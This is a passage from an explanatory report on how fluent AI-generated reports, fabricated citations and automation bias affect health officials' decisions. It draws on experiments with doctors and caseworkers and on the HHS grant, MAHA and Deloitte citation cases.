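In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) controlled answer quality more directly. They used a model to write pairs of answers to 30 questions, with one answer based on relevant sources and the other on incomplete sources or none. The 21 online workers trusted the better answer more in only 84 of 300 comparisons. In the rest, they preferred the worse answer or saw no difference. The workers' comments show that they often preferred an answer because it was clear or practical, and that specific examples made an answer seem trustworthy whether or not the examples were factual.

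The researchers then showed the same pairs with an accurate note on each answer, for example that it had no traceable source. With these notes, workers favoured the better answer in 165 comparisons. Most people can use information about quality when it is stated plainly, but a fluent report rarely comes with a note on what it left out.

### Stated confidence and calibration

A report could help readers by showing how sure they should be of each figure. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Suppose a model estimates lead prevalence in 20 districts, with 90% confidence in ten of the estimates and 60% in the other ten. It is well calibrated if nine of the 90% estimates and six of the 60% estimates are right. If only six of the 90% estimates are right, the model is overconfident about them by 30 percentage points.

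Readers can be badly calibrated too. In that last case, 12 of the 20 estimates are right, so a reader who felt 90% sure of each one would be overconfident by 30 percentage points overall and would not know which districts to check first.

Steyvers and colleagues found that models' internal probabilities often contain better information about the models' reliability than readers receive. These probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, scoring 0.75 to 0.78 on the measure described earlier. Participants who read only the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. When they misjudged the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, they usually overestimated it.

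Wording can narrow this gap. When the researchers had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", participants' confidence rose and fell accordingly. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, participants' estimates were closer to the model's true accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A health official warned that Harbour's rate is uncertain, however, could look up the correct figure in the department's own records.

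*I'm Not Sure, But* (2024) found a larger benefit. In an experiment with 404 people answering medical questions, first-person expressions of doubt reduced reliance on wrong answers and made participants more accurate. Impersonal wording, such as "there is uncertainty", worked less well. Microsoft's guide for software designers, *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, recommends first-person wording but warns that such measures can backfire and advises testing them with users.

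More detailed warnings are not necessarily better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a model's answers, half of them wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no confidence information, and the other three saw it for the whole answer, each reasoning step or each word, respectively.

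None of the three displays made participants more accurate. Colouring individual words by uncertainty raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. Participants who saw scores for each reasoning step followed links on an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group with no display, and also searched the web less. They may have felt that the scores made their own checking unnecessary.

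The group with no display was overconfident in its answers when the model was wrong. These participants chose the right answer in 53% of those cases, about the same as guessing between the two options, but rated their confidence in those answers at 4.1 out of 5.

A warning can also change how much people trust a model without changing how much they rely on it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested software that sets out the evidence for each claim in a model's answer about research papers. The 26 participants reported less trust in the model when they used the software, but the study found no significant change in how much they relied on the answers.

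### Readers who distrust AI, and readers who know the subject

Some readers trust a text less when they know a model wrote it. Shekar and colleagues told another 100 participants that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of who wrote them. Participants trusted the model's high-accuracy answers less when the label mentioned AI than when it named only a doctor. The researchers found no such difference for low-accuracy answers, so the AI label did not clearly protect participants from bad advice.

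Three physicians who knew which answers came from the model rated them as less accurate and less complete than the doctors' answers. Six others, who did not know, saw no significant difference. The groups were small and made up of different people, but the results suggest that the first group's scepticism came at least partly from knowing the source. Distrusting all AI reports equally would not help an official identify the wrong ones, though it might prompt a check.

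Knowledge of the subject helps more because it lets a reader notice particular faults. The SciArena researchers marked down citations that did not support the claim, and a second expert with a similar background agreed with their choices 82% of the time (87% in healthcare). In a smaller study, *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), 11 of 15 researchers said they had to keep rebuilding their trust in AI tools by checking the output. One said of a reference, "I'm sure that's a real citation, but there really is no connection."

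A reader's expertise covers only part of most reports, though. A recommendation on lead testing might combine blood test results with data on old housing, insurance and population. An epidemiologist could spot an implausible infection rate at once but not know whether a figure for peeling paint was right. Readers can also be too confident in what they know. Some of Łajewska and Balog's participants ignored accurate notes about an answer's quality because they felt they already knew the topic.

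### From volunteers to health officials

None of these experiments tested health officials deciding where to send resources. Most participants were online workers with nothing at stake, and Villavicencio and colleagues excluded people with medical jobs. The answers were usually a few sentences or paragraphs long. The effect sizes are therefore weak evidence of how an official would respond to a 20-page report.

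Officials have some advantages because they may know the city, have access to its surveillance data and have to defend the decision afterwards. Someone who has worked on lead in Chicago would probably ask why West Englewood was missing from a list of priorities. The SciArena results also suggest that trained readers pay more attention to whether a source is relevant.

Other working conditions make it more tempting to rely on the cues. Voters on the two platforms compared two answers side by side, but an official usually gets one report and has nothing to compare it with. People often request a report because they don't know the subject well. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) concludes from earlier research that users rarely check models' output systematically, and that when time is short they often trust it instead of checking. This overlaps with automation bias,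 the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, which researchers have also studied in professionals.

A report can also mislead careful readers when its facts are right but its recommendation is wrong, as when it ranks Eastside ahead of Harbour. An official who checks every case count and finds no errors could easily trust the ranking too.

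## Have fabricated sources reached real health policy?

Since May 2025, readers have found citations of nonexistent studies in a US federal report on children's health, a Canadian province's health workforce plan and the new rules for a US federal grant programme. A judge blocked the grant rules, partly because the Department of Health and Human Services had so little evidence for them. No one has shown that a model's mistake misdirected health funding in any of these cases.

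### The teen pregnancy grants

Congress has funded the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program since 2010 and gave it $101 million for 2026. Three-quarters of the grant money is for Tier 1 projects, which must repeat programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". The rest is for Tier 2 projects, which develop and test new approaches. Congress set aside a separate $35 million for abstinence-only education, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026).

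On 23 June 2026, HHS published two notices inviting applications for new grants under new conditions. Three days later it cancelled most of the existing grants, which were due to run until 2028. It cancelled 53 of 67, in more than two dozen states, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026), although the court describes the cancellations as covering "virtually all" of the grants.

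The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) offered about $63.4 million for new Tier 1 grants and $8.3 million for Tier 2, according to its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026). It apparently planned to use money that would otherwise have gone to the cancelled projects. One of these belonged to Children's Aid, a New York charity that had expected $936,700 a year until 2028, according to Langreo's *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program* (2026).

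New applicants had to include abstinence education and teach "body literacy", by which HHS meant understanding how a healthy body works. They also had to warn teenagers about the health risks of contraception, let parents withdraw their children from sessions, and follow the agency's priorities, which included ending diversity programmes.

Hennepin County in Minnesota, King County in Washington State, and Planned Parenthood of the Heartland sued on 14 July after losing grants. SIECUS, a sex education charity that had no grant of its own, joined them.

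### The seven citations

In the notices, HHS cited journal articles to support its claim that girls who learn body literacy "are much more likely to remain abstinent compared to their body-illiterate peers". The plaintiffs submitted a sworn statement from Kate Talmor, who had looked for all seven articles cited in the notices and could not find five of them as cited. Two of the five appeared to be invented, and the other three had titles similar to those of real articles in different journals.

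Hennepin County's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion* (2026) adds that the real articles would not have supported HHS's claims, so correcting the journal names would not have fixed at least two of the false references. HHS cited one article on how adolescents make sexual decisions, but it examines sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners. Another reviews how well fertility-awareness methods work as family planning, and does not show that body literacy makes girls more likely to remain abstinent.

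The plaintiffs argued that HHS had probably used AI to draft the notices. Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that the notices cited studies that appeared not to exist or not to support the claims, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". But he did not find that anyone had used AI, and he did not identify who wrote the notices or how.

The pattern of errors fits a language model, which can predict a plausible author, title and journal separately and so put a real researcher's name beside a nearly correct title and the wrong journal. A careless person could also have copied the references from another faulty document. If a model did write them, it may have been working without web search, since five of the seven references were bad, whereas Rao and colleagues found that 3% to 13% of links were invented when models could search. Seven references are too few to settle this, though,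 and Rao and colleagues measured links rather than journal references.

The opinion contains no explanation from HHS of the citations. The department did not immediately comment on the ruling to Education Week, and it did not answer The Washington Post's request for comment, according to HealthDay (2026).

### The "arbitrary and capricious" test

US courts can set aside a federal agency's decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious". A decision fails this test if the agency did any of the following:

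- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider
- ignored an important part of the problem
- gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence it had
- reached a conclusion too implausible to be a matter of expert judgment

The agency only has to act reasonably and explain its reasons, and a judge may not replace its policy with a better one. Cooper accepted that HHS was entitled to its own views on teenage pregnancy, including whether it was worth preventing.

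A false citation does not automatically make a policy unlawful, because an agency with ten sound studies and one invented one may still have a reasonable explanation. The false citations counted against HHS because it had little other evidence for requiring body literacy, and had itself written of a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide".

Cooper found that the plaintiffs were likely to win on several grounds. One was vagueness, because HHS had not defined terms such as "gender ideology" or the "normalisation" of teenage sex, so applicants could not tell what it prohibited. Another was that HHS had changed long-standing practice without giving reasons. For example, it had cut Tier 1 grants from five years to two and stopped referring to the expert review it had used to identify effective programmes. Cooper also objected to individual conditions.

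| Condition | Main objections |
|---|---|
| Abstinence education | The evidence before the court showed that teaching only abstinence does not generally reduce pregnancy, and Congress funds it separately |
| Body literacy | HHS had little evidence that it works, and no existing pregnancy prevention programme seemed to meet the new requirements |
| Warnings about contraception | HHS ignored evidence against its suggestion that birth control can cause infertility later |
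| Parents' right to withdraw children | HHS relied on a Supreme Court decision about schools, but many projects work outside them |
| No "sexually explicit" content | Staff cannot run an effective pregnancy prevention programme without discussing sex |
| Promoting marriage and parenthood | This fits poorly with a programme that Congress created to reduce teenage pregnancy |

The false citations take up only one sentence and a supporting quotation in the 61-page opinion, although HealthDay's article presents them as central to the ruling. If HHS had left them out, Cooper would probably have reached the same result on the other grounds.

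HHS argued that it could change its priorities without proving the new policy better than the old one, and that a full discussion of the merits was impossible at such short notice. At the hearing, its lawyer also said that not every part of a project had to cover abstinence or body literacy. Cooper rejected that claim because HHS's published documents contained no such exception, and courts judge an agency by the reasons it gave when it made the decision. The same principle would make it hard for HHS to defend the June notices by replacing the false studies with real ones. It could still issue new notices with better evidence.

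### Why the cancelled grants stayed cancelled

In *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026), the court stopped HHS from applying the new policy until the case ends. It did not restore the 53 grants.

The obstacle was the Tucker Act, which sends most contract claims against the US government for more than $10,000 to a specialist court, the Court of Federal Claims. Two Supreme Court rulings in 2025 left judges unsure when the Act applies to organisations that want cancelled grants back. HHS had made these grants through "cooperative agreements". Whether those count as contracts depends partly on whether the government receives something in return, and lower courts disagree about how much it must receive. An appeals court had not yet decided two cases on the question.

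SIECUS had no agreement with HHS, so the contract problem probably did not apply to it. But to win a temporary order, a plaintiff must also show harm that a later judgment could not repair, and SIECUS mainly expected to lose membership fees, which was not enough. The three organisations that had lost grants could show that kind of harm. King County, for instance, was about to lose three years of research on a programme for young men in the justice and child welfare systems. But the contract problem made it uncertain whether these three could sue in Cooper's court. He also noted that if he ordered HHS to pay and was later found to be wrong, the government might never recover the money.

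The ruling is preliminary, and Cooper warned that his conclusions could change after he had seen the full record. On 2 September the plaintiffs asked him to order that the programme's funds be held. HHS opposed the request on 11 September, according to a list of filings kept by Georgetown Law. As of 22 September the list showed no decision on the request, and no later ruling or appeal seems to have been reported.

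### The 2025 report on children's health

In May 2025, the White House published the "Make America Healthy Again" report, an assessment of children's health led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Several of the studies it cited did not exist. According to HealthDay, The Washington Post counted 522 scientific footnotes in the first version and found that at least 21 of the links were dead. A link can also die because a real page has moved, so 21 is not a count of invented studies.

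The news outlet NOTUS first reported the missing studies. The White House blamed formatting problems and posted a corrected version of the report. HHS said the substance was unchanged.

The evidence of AI use is better here than in the grant case. The Post found that some of the web addresses contained a tag that OpenAI's software attaches to references, so someone had probably used ChatGPT to find or format at least some of the sources. The tag does not show which false references came from the model, or whether a model wrote any of the report's text.

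The report was a broad assessment and did not allocate money. An official could still have relied on one of its invented studies in a later decision, but nobody seems to have traced a particular grant or budget to any of them.

### Newfoundland and Labrador's workforce plan

Newfoundland and Labrador, a Canadian province short of nurses and doctors, paid the consulting firm Deloitte nearly $1.6 million for a health workforce plan. Its health department commissioned the 526-page plan and published it in May 2025. The plan covers virtual care, incentives to keep staff and the effects of the pandemic on health workers, according to Paoli (2025) in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*.

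That November, the Independent, a local news outlet, reported that the plan cited academic papers that did not exist. Some of the false references named real researchers, including people who said they had never worked together. One listed Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, as an author alongside six other people, only three of whom she had worked with.

Deloitte confirmed that it had used AI, but only to support "a small number of research citations", and said that AI did not write the report. This confirmation is firmer evidence of AI use than in either US case, although Deloitte did not say whether AI had produced the references the Independent found. The company promised to correct the citations and said it stood behind its recommendations. The plan was still on the government's website two days after the Independent's story. When Paoli's article came out the next day, neither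 the premier's office nor the health department had publicly addressed the errors.

A month earlier, Deloitte had faced similar complaints over a report for the Australian government on its welfare system. A researcher had found references to nonexistent papers and an invented quotation from a court judgment. In a revised version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model from OpenAI. It gave the government a partial refund but again said the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations.

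### Did the false sources change any decisions?

A false source affects a decision if officials would have decided differently without it. In other cases, someone adds the source to support a choice already made. The order of events can help to tell these cases apart, and so can the way officials respond when they learn that the source is false.

In the grant case, most of the evidence suggests that the false citations were decoration for a policy HHS already wanted. HHS had tried to impose many of the same conditions in July 2025, almost a year before it published the notices with the false citations. Judge Beryl Howell struck down that earlier policy in October 2025. She found that it rested only on ideological and political preferences "contrived out of thin air", as Bloomberg Law's *Judge Cuts Trump HHS Teen Pregnancy Prevention Grant Conditions* (2025) reports. At the 2026 hearing, HHS's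 lawyer said the agency had changed course "because of the incoming administration". HHS's stated reasons for cancelling the existing grants were its new priorities and its objections to teaching materials.

The requirement to teach body literacy was new in 2026, and the false citations supported it. An official could have read a draft with impressive references and decided to make body literacy compulsory. But HHS also offered Tier 2 money to identify body literacy programmes that work, so its staff seem to have known that the evidence was missing. Nobody outside the department can rule out that the citations had some influence on the requirement without seeing the internal drafts and emails.

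Even citations added for show can affect people who had no part in the decision. Four days after suing, King County applied for a Tier 2 grant under the new rules. It proposed an abstinence-only programme for teenagers who are not sexually active, and said it had done its best to comply with vague priorities. Other applicants may have believed the claim about body literacy and designed lessons around it.

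Of the three, the Newfoundland plan is the most likely to contain a steering error, because Deloitte used conclusions from made-up papers in its cost-effectiveness analyses. Suppose a province is choosing between a cash bonus and paid training to keep nurses. If the analysis uses an invented finding that the bonus keeps twice as many nurses per dollar, it will rank the bonus first, and deleting the reference would not correct that ranking. The province may then give the bonus priority in its budget.

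Deloitte says its corrections do not affect the findings. That could be true if the false papers only repeated what real ones had shown, or if they concerned minor options. Rerunning the analyses without those papers would show whether any recommendation changes, but Deloitte mentioned no such test in its statement to Paoli. Nobody has reported that the province spent money on a recommendation that depended on a false paper.

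### Failed checking and misdirected money

These cases are much better evidence that people failed to check sources than that models misdirected money. Anyone could have found the problem by searching for the titles of the seven articles in the HHS notices, probably in less than an hour. If the notices went through the reviews by political appointees and the White House budget office that NOTUS described, several people handled them before publication without catching the false references.

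In all three cases, outsiders found the errors after publication. The plaintiffs, who were trying to win a lawsuit, exposed the false citations in the HHS notices within about three weeks. The Newfoundland plan was public for six months before the Independent reported its errors. Errors are easier to find when reference lists are short and opponents are motivated to check them, but most health plans don't attract lawsuits or investigative reporters.

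No documented case seems to meet all three conditions for showing that a model misdirected health money: the model produced a wrong recommendation, an agency followed it, and verified data supported a better use of the money. The grant case involves money, but nobody has established that HHS used a model, and the decision seems to have come first. In Newfoundland, Deloitte admits using AI, but no known spending resulted from the errors.

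That is only weak evidence that it has not happened. Agencies rarely publish the AI reports their staff read, so outsiders may never see the recommendation. A wrong ranking, such as placing Eastside ahead of Harbour, is also harder for a journalist to spot than an invented study, because every citation in the report may be genuine.

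## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Agencies usually guard against a wrong report by having an expert review it, as CDC's guidance recommends. In experiments, trained people reject some wrong AI advice but follow a lot of it, and they also ignore some correct advice. No published trial seems to have given public health staff a flawed report to review, so the closest evidence comes from doctors and benefits caseworkers.

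Suppose an official has to approve a report that puts Eastside ahead of Harbour for new lead tests. To catch the mistake, the official needs:

- data, in this case the number of tests in each district as well as the number of cases
- time to redo the ranking and not just read it
- enough skill to see that total cases are the wrong measure when the aim is to find affected children
- authority to send the report back, even if a director already likes it
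- a reason to look, since every figure in the report is correct

An official who lacks any one of these will probably approve the report. Most experiments test only skill and attention, because participants are free to refuse the advice and are often not allowed to look anything up.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

Some of the clearest measurements of automation bias come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and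 45.5%.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, ordinary references or neither. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored an average of 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose recommendations had no errors.

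The averages probably understate the effect on doctors who read a wrong recommendation, because they include the three cases without planted errors and because, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. But no group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

Looking at the sources did not reliably protect doctors from error either. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors each answer 16 questions about skin conditions. The doctors chose an answer, then saw a model's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They marked whether each passage supported the model's answer before making a final choice. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

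In 48 cases, the doctor started with the right answer and the model gave a wrong one. The doctor kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the passages supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one passage seemed to support it.

These doctors read the cited text before deciding, as agencies ask careful reviewers to do. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof even if it does not establish the answer. However, the numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign misleading passages at random, so the questions with such passages may have been harder. The study also had no control group, so some of the overall improvement may have come from taking a second look.

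Bad advice also gets past clinicians in ordinary practice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 records from 16 clinics in Kenya where staff could ask GPT-4o for advice. The doctors found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 records. Clinicians appeared to have adopted this advice fully in 25 of these and partly in 42. Follow-up found no patients harmed by it.

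The Kenyan clinicians changed nothing in response to the model in 62% of all the records, although most of its advice was good. Reviewers found safety concerns in the clinicians' own notes in 547 records, but the model's advice reduced a risk in only 118.

### Caseworkers and members of the public

Benefits caseworkers do work closer to that of a health agency's staff. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. Thirty-one worked without suggestions, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion on every question. The researchers controlled how many suggestions were right.

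| Share of suggestions that were right (%) | Caseworkers' accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49.0 |
| 53 to 73 | 57.1 |
| 80 to 93 | 73.2 |
| 96 to 100 | 76.3 |

Even a poor chatbot helped caseworkers on average, because most of its suggestions were right. But on easy questions, which caseworkers most often got right without help, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. Many caseworkers evidently gave up answers they would have got right alone.

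Caseworkers also didn't always follow correct advice. On hard questions, they scored 65% when every chatbot suggestion was right, compared with 22% for those without suggestions. They could have scored 100% by following every suggestion, but they had no way to know that. The researchers had asked them not to use Google or other tools, so the results may not apply to reviewers who can look up the answer.

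People without training seem to do even worse. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and how urgently to seek care. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used their usual methods, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

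When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. They did worse than the control group at this and no better at choosing how urgently to seek care. This was partly because people left out important details, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely.

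Users also filtered the answers poorly. Only 34.0% of the conditions the models suggested during the conversations were correct, and users' final lists were barely better, at 38.7%. All three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But an official who forwards a model's list of priority districts without new information would have the same difficulty telling good entries from bad.

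Researchers have run a few experiments with civil servants, but none seems to involve a report on where to send health resources. The OECD warns that civil servants who use AI to research and design policy may develop automation bias, and calls for more research.

### Human and AI combinations

Combining a person with an AI system does not guarantee a better result than using one of them alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

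Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the gap between two average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary. The second gap varied with the task and with whether people or the AI were better at it.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
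|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | 0.19 (could be due to chance) |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | 0.46 |

Two tasks from one of the pooled experiments illustrate the last two rows. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who know a task well are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

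If this also holds in health agencies, the value of a review depends heavily on who does it. An epidemiologist with the current test results for Harbour is like the people classifying birds, while a manager who has only the model's report is more like the people judging hotel reviews, and may replace a correct ranking with a worse one.

Most of the pooled experiments predate the wide use of language models, but a trial published in 2024 found a similar pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the trial, in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a later trial in which GPT-4 improved doctors' scores on patient-care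 tasks, but the doctors using it took longer and did not clearly outperform the model alone.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined several people's diagnoses with several models' were more accurate than people or models alone, because people and models tended to make different mistakes. Pooling diagnoses differs from review, where a person who reads the model's answer first may repeat its mistakes rather than offset them.

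### Green's argument against oversight policies

For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies. He concluded that they rely on people to correct algorithms' mistakes, although the evidence suggests that people cannot do this well. He argues that the policies can make matters worse, because the promise of a human check makes a flawed algorithm seem safe enough to adopt. If the algorithm then causes harm, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the person who was supposed to stop it.

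Suppose the official approves the report that favours Eastside, and children in Harbour go untested. The company can say that its product only gave advice, and the agency can say that an expert approved the report. The official, who had an hour for the review and no figures on testing, is responsible for an error they had little chance of finding. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green as saying that human overseers often review many cases on a tight schedule.

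Green would instead require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using it and show evidence that the proposed form of human review works. The public could then examine that evidence.

The argument depends on the claim that reviewers cannot reliably catch serious errors. If they caught nearly all of them, it would be fair to hold them responsible for the few they missed. One could still want reviewers who miss many errors, since a check that catches half of the mistakes is better than no check. Green objects that officials treat such a check as a guarantee and adopt tools they would otherwise reject.

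He last revised the article in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A model's report gives a reviewer more to check than a score alone, because it includes reasons and sources. Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that these can mislead reviewers as well as help them.

### Can agencies make review work better?

Some of the evidence for automation bias comes from studies of people who had little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three tested experts on tasks that resembled their real work and found much weaker bias. The four studies that found no automation bias also tested experts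 on suitable tasks.

The trials with doctors weaken this reply to Green, because they tested qualified people on medical questions and still found substantial effects. But those trials used written cases, and no patient depended on the answers. In a trial with real consultations, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, the notes of doctors with a chatbot's help were almost indistinguishable from those of doctors without it. The doctors therefore probably did not copy the chatbot's assessments, but this does not show that they would have caught a wrong one.

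Training may help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models when they have had AI training or when the work is more collaborative. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still followed planted errors, but without an untrained group for comparison, we can't tell whether the training helped.

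The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the strength and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. An official who has to defend a ranking to a city council may check it more carefully than a volunteer would. But accountability cannot replace missing data, and accountability without the data would produce the situation Green describes.

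A reviewer could also form a view before seeing the model's answer. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study did this, and overall they kept their right answer in 65% of the cases where the model was wrong. That is far from blind deference, but none of the doctors saw the model's answer first, so the study can't show how much the order helped. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. On average, the combination did slightly better than either alone, but the difference could be due to chance.

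The best direct evidence for changing working methods concerns how the model presents its answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Some had no AI support, and the rest saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats.

| Format | Change in accuracy compared with no AI (percentage points) | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis (%) |
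|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 5.0 (could be due to chance) | 25 to 31 |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 2.5 (could be due to chance) | 63 to 80 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 | 30 |

Radiologists followed wrong advice most often when it came at the top of a ranked list, a format a model might also use to present priority districts. The step-by-step answers had an advantage partly because they were more accurate to begin with. The advantage disappeared when the researchers compared only cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong. An agency could reasonably ask for the reasoning behind a ranking, but should not expect this to fix poor review.

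Giving reviewers more time might reduce the damage from their mistakes without making them less frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), they abandoned a correct judgment because of wrong advice. Time pressure did not change that rate, but it made the errors larger.

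Not every refusal improves a decision. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports that clinicians rejected an AI tool's diagnosis in 104 of the 499 cases where they had initially disagreed with it. Their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of the 104. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts reviewed 1,000 answers that a model gave after flagging a problem in a clinician's notes. They rated 918 safe and appropriate or mostly so, but judged the clinicians' decisions unjustified in 716 cases. Reviewers benefit from the authority to refuse when they have a good basis for refusing, such as a count that contradicts the report.

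### Errors of omission

A report can also be wrong because of what it leaves out. Reviewers usually check a text sentence by sentence, so they can miss a district that the report never mentions. An official reviewing one of the lead study's Chicago lists could have confirmed every figure for Austin, Englewood and North Lawndale without noticing that West Englewood was missing.

Research on older automated systems has found the same weakness. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people using such systems in aviation and monitoring tasks overlooked problems that the system had failed to flag. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a study of software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. The software's incorrect prompts made readers miss cancers they had found without its help. Those readers could see the whole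 image, but an official may never see the data on a district that a report omits.

Language models leave out important information fairly often. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical care doctors reviewed a model's recommendations in 20 cases. They found clinically important information missing in six and incorrect content in three. In Kenya, the model left out a critical possible diagnosis in 37 of the cases where its advice was harmful. These reviewers could spot the gaps because they had the patient's record and knew what a complete answer should contain.

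Systems that use selective prediction, withholding advice when their confidence is low, can create another kind of omission. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found less harm overall but more false negatives, or missed cases. A health official could make a similar mistake by assuming that a district missing from a report has no problem, when the model had found no data on it.

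Many of the experiments probably make omissions look easier to catch than they are. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study and the Los Angeles caseworkers answered multiple-choice questions, so the correct answer was always on the page, even when the model recommended another. A reviewer reading a report that names three of Chicago's 77 community areas has no such list. To notice that West Englewood is missing, a reviewer who doesn't already know about it needs an outside source covering all 77.

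## How can an agency test a report before acting on it?

An agency can rank every district from verified data before anyone reads the model's report. Staff can then list each difference between the two rankings and ask for a sourced reason. This exposes districts that the report omitted or ranked wrongly. The agency's own ranking can also be wrong, so a difference is a reason to investigate, not proof that the model made a mistake.

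### Comparing the report with a baseline

Suppose the health department in the invented city has 500 lead tests to place, and no district's clinics can carry out more than 250. The department could take five steps:

1. Write down the aim, the measures and their weights.
2. Compute a baseline ranking of every district from verified data.
3. Ask the model for its ranking, with the same aim and weights in the request.
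4. List every difference, including districts the report never mentions.
5. Require a source for each difference, and have a person read it.

Staff set the aim first because, once they have seen the model's list, they may pick weights that match it. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), which examines models' moral reasoning in healthcare, names several principles for sharing out scarce medical resources, including maximising benefit, treating people equally and putting the worst off first. A request that states no principle leaves the choice to the model. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), all 11 models favoured justice over other ethical principles, including patient benefit, and justice most often meant equal shares. In the invented city, an equal split would find about 17 affected children, compared with 25 under the best split.

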